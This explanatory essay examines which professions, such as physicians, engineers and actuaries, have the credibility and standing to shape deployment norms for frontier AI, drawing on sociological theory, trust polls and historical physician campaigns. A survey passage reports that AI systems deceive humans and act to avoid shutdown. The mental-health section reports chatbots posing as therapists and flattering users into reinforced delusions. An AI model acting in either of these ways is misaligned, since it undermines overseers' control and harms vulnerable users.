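# Which Professions Have the Credibility to Shape Norms for Frontier AI, and Why

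## What makes a profession's word count

A professional norm is a rule or expectation to which members of an expert occupation, such as medicine or engineering, hold one another. Physicians, engineers, statisticians and actuaries have often used such norms, and the public's respect for their work, to influence how society handles a dangerous or opaque technology. The question now is who could do the same for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A handful of companies build them, outsiders can examine them only in part, and one company's decision to release a model can affect people in most countries. Legislators, buyers and ordinary users mostly cannot judge such a model for themselves, so they have to decide whose judgement to rely on.

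### The terms

A profession is an occupation with a body of expert knowledge, controlled entry, a code of conduct and a way to discipline its members. Physicians, the standard example, must pass examinations to enter, work under a written code and can lose the right to practise. "Professionalising" a field means moving it towards this model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a report on the young industry that checks AI systems, says professionalisation usually involves training or certification and may also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices.

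AI research is more loosely organised than a profession like medicine. The people who train large models share methods and conferences, but they don't need a licence, and no board can bar them from practising. The wider term "professional community" covers both fields. Sharma (2025) proposes closing this gap by making AI engineering a self-governing profession.

Credibility is other people's readiness to accept a community's word on a matter they cannot check themselves. A patient relies on a pharmacist's credibility when taking a tablet the pharmacist called safe, and opinion polls on trusted occupations try to measure credibility across the public. Standing is a recognised right to be heard or obeyed on a particular question, so it is narrower than credibility. A city's bridge engineer can close a cracked bridge, which even the city's most trusted cardiologist has no right to do. Jurisdiction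 is the set of tasks or questions that a profession successfully claims as its own, as medicine claims the diagnosis of disease.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. At the end of 2026, it includes the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which newer models will replace in a year or so.

A deployment norm is a shared expectation or rule about whether, to whom and under what conditions someone releases or uses an AI system. For example, a developer may be expected to let outsiders test a new model before releasing it to the public. A legislature may write such a norm into law, but the norm can exist without a law. In the Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), a discussion of non-binding AI governance, the legal scholar Gary Marchant uses "soft law" to mean substantive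 commitments that a government cannot directly enforce, and he includes professional associations' codes of conduct.

### Four supports, and one bridge inspector

It is reasonable to take a profession's word when it has knowledge that outsiders lack, its members answer for their conduct through licences and discipline, it is independent of the people it judges, and it has a record of being right. But the knowledge gap also puts clients at risk, because those who most need an expert are the least able to spot a bad one. The University of Oxford's *Professional codes of ethics* describes a "power gradient" between professionals and everyone else, and derives professionals' duties from it.

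Imagine a bridge inspector who has all four supports. She trained in structural engineering, a state board can revoke her licence, she is paid by the city rather than the builder, and the bridges she passed are still standing. We can then remove one support at a time, leaving the other three in place.

Her knowledge may not cover what she is asked to assess. The city asks her to assess a deck made of a new composite that ages very differently from steel. She is honest and independent, and her record on steel is excellent, but her judgement on this deck is worth little. Drivers can't tell, because the certificate looks the same as all her others.

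A skilled person can lack accountability. Suppose a retired engineer of equal skill, who holds no licence and reports to nobody, took her place. He may well be right every time, but he would risk nothing by skipping a pier, and a code of ethics may not help much. *Frameworks & Modes*, C4E Journal's annotated reading list on AI ethics, summarises a 2018 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues put ethical decisions to software engineering students and professionals. Explicitly telling them to consult the Association for Computing Machinery's code made no difference to their choices. The experiment tested a code with no penalty behind it, so it leaves open what a code backed by a disciplinary board could do. Even a board may miss a breach that nobody sees, such as a skipped pier. In the same reading list, a 1983 comparison of professions by the sociologist Andrew Abbott found that enforcement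 of ethics codes depends on how visible a breach is.

An inspector can lose her independence while her skill, licence and record remain intact. Suppose the builder pays her and also picks the inspector for the next job. She need not write anything false, but a borderline crack goes into the report under "monitor" when it might otherwise have gone under "close".

A profession's record is the support that people most easily overrate. Suppose that a bridge with no real inspection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any year, and that an inspector has passed 50 bridges, none of which collapsed in the next ten years. If she had passed them all without inspecting them, the chance of no collapse in those 500 bridge-years would still be 0.999^500, or about 61%. Her clean record therefore raises the odds that she is good rather than useless by a factor of at most 1/0.61, or roughly 1.6. A clean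 record is weaker evidence when the disaster is rarer. This problem is severe for frontier AI because the failures that people fear most have few precedents or none, and developers replace their models within months, so nobody has had time to build a long record of predicting which releases go wrong.

### Abbott: professions compete for territory

A profession can be believed without having the right to decide. Abbott's book *The System of Professions* (1988) is the best-known account of how occupations win that right. Drawing on his doctoral study of the rise of psychiatry, he built a general model in which professions compete for jurisdiction much as species compete in an ecology. *The system of professions*, a review that shares the book's title, explains that competition begins when a social or technical change weakens one profession's hold on a problem or opens a new niche, as computers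 did. Rival groups then claim the problem. Sometimes one group takes it over from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, and sometimes they negotiate a division of the work, as lawyers and accountants did.

In Abbott's view, professions win these contests through abstract knowledge. In a passage from the book quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he points out that beauticians can get licences and real estate has ethics codes, yet "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". Medicine had done this with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children, turning each into something for doctors to treat. The process can also reverse. Cataloguing was once an esoteric skill of librarians, but after they codified it, it moved down to the clerical grades of the profession.

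AI researchers already look like a profession by Abbott's criterion, because they have plenty of abstract knowledge and have used it to move into translation, medical imaging and mathematics. But they don't meet the stricter definition above, since they have no controlled entry and no system for disciplining members. Abbott's criterion helps to predict which group will end up with a new area of work, while the stricter definition bears on whether outsiders have reason to trust that group.

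His theory also gives reason for some suspicion when a group announces that AI safety is really an engineering problem, or really an insurance problem. The group may be right, but it is also bidding for work. The theory is limited as a forecasting tool because, as the reviewer found, it has no formula for weighing its many factors. It can suggest where a contest will break out but not who will win.

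### Haas: experts and officials who do not know what to do

Abbott explains rivalry between expert groups. The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to know why governments listen to any of them. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

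- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their domain, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a policy project, presumably undertaken because they think it will make people better off

A licence appears nowhere on the list. A loose international network can qualify, and a national profession whose members disagree about causes may not.

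Haas describes the route to influence as uncertainty, then interpretation, then institutionalisation. Officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, such as damage to the ozone layer, one of the cases in the issue. Often they notice how little they understand only after a crisis. Haas thinks a crisis also weakens ordinary power politics, because leaders who cannot tell which policy will help them keep office, or who their allies will be, have less reason to resist advice. They turn to specialists, who explain causes and effects and set out the options. Some of these specialists then gain power inside ministries and international secretariats, and their way of seeing the problem can outlast the crisis. Governments had meanwhile come to employ many more specialists. US federal scientific and technical staff grew from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983.

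He acknowledges that the effect can be weak. Even technical policy choices determine who gains and who loses. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided, politics tends to decide the outcome. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and temporary at best. Scientists inside a bureaucracy also face pressure from the institutions that employ them.

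Haas's contributors drew on two schools that disagree about why leaders listen to experts. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to credible technical advice, while more sceptical political scientists expect them to defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. The difference matters for AI because, on the sceptical view, leaders mostly use a profession's credibility to advance their own ends.

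Palladino's *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet* comes closest to a test on AI. It examines the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up in 2018, and concludes that the group was a true epistemic community, strongly committed to fundamental rights, and that it influenced the Commission's later policymaking. Palladino acknowledges that the case was favourable, because the technology was new and complex and the Commission had chosen members partly to draft ethical guidelines. The study is decent evidence that Haas's mechanism can operate in AI, but it does little to separate the two schools, because a Commission that picks its own experts may pick those likely to give the answer it wants.

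### From being believed to setting a norm

Professional norms can do only a limited amount to govern AI, according to Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt's chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance*, a summary from their Harvard research centre, the Berkman Klein Center, describes such norms as "certainly not sufficient". Gasser and Schmitt are optimistic, though, that norms growing from the bottom up could serve as a reservoir for other accountability mechanisms. For example, a court deciding whether a developer was careless needs some idea of what careful developers do, and a working professional norm can supply it. According to a summary in C4E Journal, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks medicine's common duties and legal accountability. This suggests that there are still fairly few such norms to draw on.

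Past professions have turned credibility into norms by several routes:

- Members issue a public warning about a danger, and some refuse to take part in it.
- The law gives a profession control of practice by reserving a task for people with a licence, a legal permission that a board can withdraw for misconduct.
- A professional society writes a technical code, a set of requirements for design, testing or inspection, and legislators often adopt it.
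- Researchers practise self-restraint and postpone or give up certain experiments in their own field.
- People who discover dangerous flaws or results agree on disclosure rules, which settle whom to tell first and when to publish.
- Specialists design tests and persuade everyone else to accept nothing weaker as proof that a product works or is safe.
- A named professional gives a sign-off, a formal statement that something meets a standard, and answers for it if it does not.
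- Independent examiners grant certification after an audit of the maker's claims.

The credibility of each route depends on different things. A warning can succeed without a licence if the speakers clearly know the subject and have nothing to gain. A sign-off is almost worthless unless the person signing has something to lose. Certification depends heavily on who pays the examiner and how much the examiner is allowed to see.

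### Using AI in a profession, and releasing it to everyone

When a hospital decides whether its physicians may let a chatbot draft discharge letters, the decision falls within medicine's existing jurisdiction. The physician who signs a letter is responsible for its contents, whatever software produced the first draft. No profession has jurisdiction over a company's decision to release the model that the chatbot runs on.

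In an awkward case between these two, members of the public ask a general model for medical or legal advice and no professional is involved. The law article *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* notes that specific rules govern a professional's advice to a client, and that no such rules exist when the adviser is an AI. It proposes the existing rules as the starting point for AI advice. That would extend a profession's reach to a model's answers in its field, but not to the release of the model as a whole.

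Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, contrasted AI with medicine in remarks published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. He said that someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot try it on the neighbours, because the Food and Drug Administration has to approve trials, whereas the maker of an AI model could train, deploy and share it as they pleased. Company codes of conduct did not impress him, because they change nothing at other companies until they become norms for all responsible researchers. American states have since begun to legislate. The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and that New York's requirements start in January 2027. These duties to publish and report fall far short of the approval that a drug trial needs.

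Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes AI governance as polycentric, meaning that many decision-makers have overlapping responsibilities and none has the final say. Professional associations are one kind of actor among many, including national lawmakers. A single authority is also unlikely because one general model drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about chest pain. A lawyer, a security engineer and a physician can each claim standing on only part of its behaviour. The developer's own researchers know the whole model best, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

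## Which professions the public trusts, and how AI scientists compare

The polling company Ipsos has asked Britons since 1983 which kinds of people they trust to tell the truth. Gallup has asked Americans since 1976 to rate the honesty and ethics of various occupations. Neither company's 2025 list included AI researchers, so anyone comparing AI researchers with physicians or engineers has to combine polls that asked different questions.

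### Nurses, engineers and doctors

Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,022 British adults by telephone between 5 and 11 November 2025, asking whether they generally trusted each of 28 types of people to tell the truth. Nurses ranked highest, trusted by 92%, followed by engineers (90%), doctors (85%), and teachers and professors (82% each). Scientists scored 81%, business leaders 31% and government ministers 14%. Doctors had scored 88% a year earlier, but two samples of this size can differ by about three points by chance.

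Trust in engineers was unusually even across the four parties that Ipsos analysed separately, with between 88% and 95% of each party's supporters trusting them. Trust in scientists ranged from 93% among Labour supporters to 68% among Reform UK supporters. Part of that gap reflects a general difference in trust, since Ipsos's average score across all 28 groups was 62% for Labour supporters and 44% for Reform UK supporters.

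Ipsos' international poll produces much lower numbers. In its *Global Trustworthiness Index 2026* (2026), doctors lead with 58% across 31 countries, followed by scientists with 57%. The sample was 23,537 adults who answered online, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026). These results don't mean that the world trusts doctors far less than Britain does, because the British question is close to a yes or no, while many people in the international poll chose neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy". Tech entrepreneurs were called trustworthy by 31% and untrustworthy by 25%, leaving 44% who chose neither. In the United States, the figures were 22% and 38%. Only teachers, doctors, scientists and soldiers had the trust of most Americans, according to Ipsos' *Professions Americans do and don’t trust* (2026).

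In Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, published in January 2026 from a poll of 1–15 December 2025, 75% of Americans rated nurses' ethical standards "high" or "very high", compared with 57% for medical doctors and 53% for pharmacists. Doctors' rating has fallen 20 points from its peak during the pandemic and is now below its pre-pandemic level. The average for the 11 occupations that Gallup tracks every year fell less, from 38% in 2020 to 29%. Democrats rated doctors 16 points higher than Republicans did. A medical association that speaks out on AI would still draw on one of the best reputations in the country, though that reputation is weaker than in 2020 and varies with party.

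### How AI scientists compare

The best comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, whose survey put identical questions about different kinds of scientist to a national panel of US adults. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used 13 statements, each scored from 1 to 5, to measure five things:

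- credibility: whether the scientists are competent and trustworthy, and share the respondent's values
- prudence: whether they avoid unintended consequences, cutting corners and acting superior
- lack of bias: whether they keep bias out of their work
- self-correction: whether the field catches mistakes, prevents fraud and takes responsibility
- benefit: whether the work helps the country and the respondent

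Survey respondents rated climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), then AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). AI scientists' overall score was significantly lower than the other two groups' in both years, and it did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans had started using AI. Some of the average scores are below, and higher numbers are always more favourable.

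| Statement about | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Shared values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit to the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Walter and colleagues conclude that worry about unintended consequences drives the difference, but the public's doubts seem broader. AI scientists do score lowest on unintended consequences, and that is where they trail climate scientists the most, by 0.66 points. But they trail by almost as much on trustworthiness (0.65). Compared with scientists in general, they are further behind on trustworthiness (0.59) and personal benefit (0.54) than on unintended consequences (0.52).

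Respondents rated AI scientists much higher on competence than on trustworthiness. The gap was 0.68 points, compared with 0.35 for scientists in general and 0.21 for climate scientists. This looks like the case of the skilled bridge inspector whose independence is in question. However, respondents were not asked who they thought AI scientists worked for, so some may have pictured a professor and others a company engineer.

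AI scientists do have one advantage in that views of them depend little on politics. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general, and 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025 for AI scientists. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists, but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025.

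Walter and colleagues' explanation is that AI has not become a partisan subject in the United States, "at least yet". Their media data fit this. People who watched more Fox News rated climate scientists lower, but by 2025 Fox viewing had no significant relation to ratings of AI scientists. Partisan outlets may not yet have given their audiences a side to take. The study did not test what causes these patterns, and its last interviews were in February 2025, so the advantage may not last.

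Credibility may also matter less in AI research. Of the five measures, credibility best predicted support for federal funding of climate science. Support for funding AI research depended most on perceived benefit, which had about twice the weight of credibility in 2025. The ratings measure only AI researchers' reputation, not the accuracy of their public statements and forecasts.

### Who should set rules for AI

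Surveys on AI governance usually ask about governments, companies and international bodies, and hardly ever about a profession. Such surveys go back at least to 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed the US public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared their results with the views of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

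Americans made similar choices in a survey that the firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants strict limits on advanced AI. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, it asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations as the top three choices, with technology companies fourth. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about half of respondents favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation. When asked whose guidance on AI safety they trusted, people most often named university AI researchers, though one in five trusted nobody. The public may therefore trust AI scientists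 outside companies more than the low rating of AI scientists in general suggests.

In the same survey, people who knew more about AI wanted more caution, while those who knew least put technology companies first. This result is weaker than it looks because Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with a quiz on what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving humans and acting to avoid a shutdown. Someone who has followed the news about AI's dangers would score well and would also be likely to want caution.

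Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports the results of a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group. Americans were divided on who should write the rules for AI, with 54% choosing the government and 53% choosing companies working together (some chose both). They agreed much more on who should test AI systems for safety before release, with 72% wanting independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18–19 June, found that 89% favoured requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

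This is the best polling evidence that experts outside government and industry have a public mandate on frontier AI. It supports a role for independent reviewers but doesn't show who should fill it. Respondents could be thinking of academic computer scientists, safety engineers or auditors, who would examine a model in very different ways.

More people favor the government than AI companies to have the final say on AI safety, even though most have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In Verasight's poll, 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies over safety, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted four months earlier, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government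 to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

Confidence in the government as a regulator also seems to depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in 2024. By February 2026, after a Republican had become president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked it. A profession whose credibility is less partisan could be useful to regulators, and Ipsos' figures suggest that engineering is a candidate, at least in Britain.

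Other surveys limited the choice to institutions. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", and the most popular named options were multinational and public-private partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have wanted an option that wasn't listed, such as a body of scientists.

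Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals whose features varied, which shows how much each feature affects the choice. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for government regulation over self-regulation by firms was about a quarter as large. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The public in these countries seems to care more about the aim of the rules than about who enforces them.

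### Does it matter who delivers the message?

Experiments can test whether the trust people report in polls changes what they believe, by giving them the same message and changing only who delivers it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran such an experiment with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper published by IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn. Participants read a short text about AI's environmental benefits or costs, from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

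The content had a large effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and one such result could easily be chance.

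The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups were in effect hearing from scientists. The result suggests that a profession's message can spread through the press without losing much force, not that the profession's credibility doesn't matter. The experiment had no company spokesperson, doctor or engineer, and it was about energy use rather than the safety of releasing a model.

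*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers a more varied experiment, conducted in China in April 2026. Each of 635 adults spent 40 seconds on a mock post about an AI risk from the social network Weibo. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Meijuan Zhang measured how credible people found the post, and their trust in AI and in science before and after. The June 2026 release contains the raw data without any findings. Each source had only about 106 readers, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it was around 0.4 standard deviations or more.

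### Being believed and being allowed to decide

Trusting someone to tell the truth is different from trusting them to decide. In the British poll, 61% trusted the ordinary person in the street to tell the truth and 52% trusted civil servants, but few people would conclude that the ordinary person should license medicines. Conversely, the American figures show many people giving the final say to a government they doubt can regulate well. In the terms used earlier, the veracity polls measure credibility, and standing has to come from another source, such as a law or a contract.

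Surveys of trust in professions also measure credibility in general rather than on a particular question. A Briton who trusts engineers may be thinking of bridges, and may have no view on whether an engineer can judge a language model. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, concluded that trust depends heavily on context. For example, trust in an AI tool that diagnoses disease may come partly from trust in the health system. The review also found that researchers often use "trust", "attitude" and "acceptance" interchangeably, and that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the studies. Most of this research is therefore about AI in general or particular uses of it, and offers little evidence about the release of a frontier model.

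Some of the professions with the most relevant skills hardly appear in polls. Neither statisticians nor actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, were among the 28 groups in Ipsos' British poll or the 21 in Gallup's. The nearest groups were pollsters, whom 45% of Britons trusted, and accountants, whom Americans rated far more positively than negatively, with no significant party gap. Neither is a good substitute, since pollsters' reputation probably depends on election forecasts and accountants mostly check past figures. But a profession can have influence without being well known to the public. Haas's expert networks worked through officials who needed advice, and actuaries could similarly persuade insurance regulators to demand better evidence.

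## Warnings and refusals: physicians on nuclear weapons, executions and chatbots

Physicians have the public reputation that actuaries lack, and they have used it against governments without waiting for a new law. In the early 1960s some of them told the public what nuclear weapons do to the body. From 1980 the American Medical Association (AMA) told its members not to take part in executions. Doctors and psychologists are now warning about AI, and some advise the companies that build it.

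### Baby teeth and the test ban

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear bombs in the open air, scattering strontium-90, a radioactive element that the body treats much like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and settled in children's bones and teeth.

In December 1958 a citizens' group in St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The physician Louise Reiss ran the Baby Tooth Survey in its first years. The crown of a baby tooth forms around the time of birth, so it records the strontium-90 that mother and child were taking in then, and researchers can collect it without surgery. Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 levels had risen over the early 1950s. Families eventually sent in about 320,000 teeth. Later analyses put the level in children born in 1963 at about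 50 times that in children born in 1950.

Almost no strontium-90 occurs in nature, so the bombs were the only plausible source. The evidence still had gaps. Children start losing their teeth at about six, so the teeth Reiss analysed in 1961 had formed before the biggest Soviet tests. She had also measured exposure, not illness, and her results could not settle scientists' disagreement about how many cancers such doses would cause.

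The cardiologist Bernard Lown and other Boston doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961. On 31 May 1962 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the group's articles on the medical consequences of nuclear war. The doctors used an attack scenario from congressional hearings to work out what would happen to medical care in Boston. They estimated that there would be about 1,700 injured people for each doctor still able to work. A doctor who gave each patient ten minutes and worked 20 hours a day would need two weeks to see everyone once. They concluded that medicine had no useful response to nuclear war and that prevention was the only option.

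In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy argued for it partly on medical grounds, speaking on television of children with "cancer in their bones". Lawrence Wittner's history *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives much of the credit to the public movement against testing, in which doctors were one group among many. *Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Test Ban* (1981), by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, emphasises the diplomacy. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the main remaining obstacle was inspection. The Americans wanted about seven on-site inspections a year, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the dispute, because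 each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from a distance.

It is hard to divide the credit for the treaty because the tests that spread fallout were also the ones that were easy to detect, so both explanations predict the same ban. Testing then moved underground, public pressure faded, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. This suggests that the medical argument had limited reach, since the teeth were evidence against fallout and had much less bearing on the weapons themselves.

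Lown returned to the issue of nuclear weapons in 1980, when he founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) with Evgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist who had treated Leonid Brezhnev. The group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for spreading "authoritative information" about atomic war. Chazov gave it access to Soviet leaders that no outside campaigner could match. He also weakened its credibility somewhat, because he was a senior Soviet official and had signed a 1973 letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits transnational groups, including IPPNW, with helping to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to halt Soviet tests in 1985. Gorbachev, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet Union's economic trouble did much more to bring about the arms cuts that followed.

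### Refusing to take part in executions

Unlike a warning, a refusal can work even if nobody with power listens, provided the task can't go ahead without the people refusing. American states began adopting lethal injection in 1977. The procedure looks medical because someone has to find a vein, give an anaesthetic and check that the prisoner is unconscious. The AMA's 1980 rule bars physicians from participating, and its later guidance counts choosing injection sites, monitoring vital signs and giving technical advice as participation. A physician may still certify the death after someone else has pronounced it.

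The rule had its greatest effect in California. In February 2006 a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, was considering whether the state's three-drug method might leave Michael Morales, a convicted murderer, awake and in pain. He told the state either to use a barbiturate alone or to have a qualified person make sure that Morales was unconscious. The state found two anesthesiologists, but they withdrew shortly before the execution after learning that they might have to intervene if Morales woke up. They said that intervening would be medically unethical. The state then tried to use the barbiturate alone, but Fogel required a licensed professional to inject it and the state could not find one in time. California has not executed anyone since, though later lawsuits and the governor's 2019 moratorium are also reasons.

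A surgeon supervised dozens of executions in Missouri before admitting in 2006 that he improvised the doses. A federal judge then ordered the state to use an anesthesiologist. Missouri wrote to 298 of them and none agreed. Their refusal failed to stop executions because an appeals court ruled in 2007 that the Constitution did not require an anesthesiologist. When the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's method in 2008, Justice Samuel Alito used medical ethics rules as an argument for the states, reasoning that a court could hardly require professionals to take part if those rules forbade it. Executions continued with paramedics, phlebotomists (technicians who draw blood) and some willing doctors.

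The norm was also weaker among physicians than the AMA's text suggests. Farber and colleagues reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2001) that 41% of the physicians they surveyed would perform at least one action that the AMA forbids in executions, and that only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject. The AMA can expel members but cannot take away their licences. North Carolina's medical board can, and it threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had overstepped its authority.

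In California, doctors' refusal to take part in executions had force because a judge had made their participation necessary. But no law requires a clinician's agreement before a company releases a chatbot, so if clinicians refused to help, the main result would be the same product with less clinical input.

### Warnings about chatbots and mental health

The American Psychological Association was among the first professional bodies to warn about chatbots. In February 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, told a Federal Trade Commission panel that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. He cited court cases about two teenagers who had consulted supposed psychologists on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters (*Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders*, The New York Times, 2025).

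The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) followed in November. It advises people not to replace a qualified professional with either a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or an app built for wellbeing. Many chatbots tend to agree with users where a good therapist would sometimes challenge them, and can reinforce a delusion. The association asked developers to build in breaks, limit the memory that makes a chat feel like a relationship, and interrupt harmful conversations. It also asked lawmakers to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It acknowledged that research on general chatbots had used methods too weak to support strong conclusions.

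The American Psychiatric Association (2025) took a similar position in slides prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stating that people were misusing chatbots for therapy, that this had caused harm, and that regulation was needed. Its members are less united about AI in treatment. In its member survey, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), 40% of respondents called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional methods, 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective, and 18% felt very informed about it.

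The largest body of clinical testimony comes from an April 2026 survey of US psychologists, which the association published as *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Of the 1,242 who answered, 97% said chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, which is an opinion about what could happen. Their reports about their own patients are more useful, with 36% saying that patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot and 15% that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But 41% of those whose patients regularly talked with chatbots said that patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a troubling case may have been more likely to reply.

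### Warnings about catastrophe

Medical statements about catastrophic AI risk have come mostly from individual doctors, several of them from the anti-nuclear movement. In May 2023 an international group of doctors and public health experts, including members of IPPNW, published a warning in *BMJ Global Health*. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reported that they compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons in the 1980s. They also called for a moratorium on developing such technology until suitable regulation exists, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Members of IPPNW and Physicians for Social Responsibility had also signed the health community's version of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*.

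Physicians for AI Safety launched in September 2026. Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*, a post on a progressive Iowa blog, reproduced a letter from one of the group's three founders, the British family doctor Richard Armitage. The group's statement is a single sentence calling for the world to treat preventing "severe harm from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Physicians, residents and medical students in any country can sign, and Ira Helfand, a former president of IPPNW, has done so. Armitage explained that the statement is short so that people can sign without endorsing any forecast or policy.

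The wording closely follows a 2023 statement by technology leaders and AI researchers, quoted in BJGP Life's *Artificial general intelligence*, a doctor's case for treating advanced AI as a health risk. The doctors replaced "the risk of extinction" with "severe harm", so a signatory can have hospitals and data breaches in mind as well as the end of humanity. This probably makes signing easier, but it also makes the signatures weaker evidence that doctors fear a catastrophe.

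Deaton seems to have been mistaken in writing that six prominent physician organisations had joined the statement. Six US bodies, including the AMA, did issue a joint text on 1 October 2026, but the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is about AI in health care. So the large associations speak as institutions about patients and clinics, while warnings about catastrophe still depend on the reputations of the doctors who sign them.

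### Clinicians inside OpenAI's process

Some clinicians have tried to change chatbots by working with the companies that make them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI said more than 170 of them had helped with its mental health work by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. The company wrote guides defining good and bad replies, had outside experts review the guides, and trained the model to follow them.

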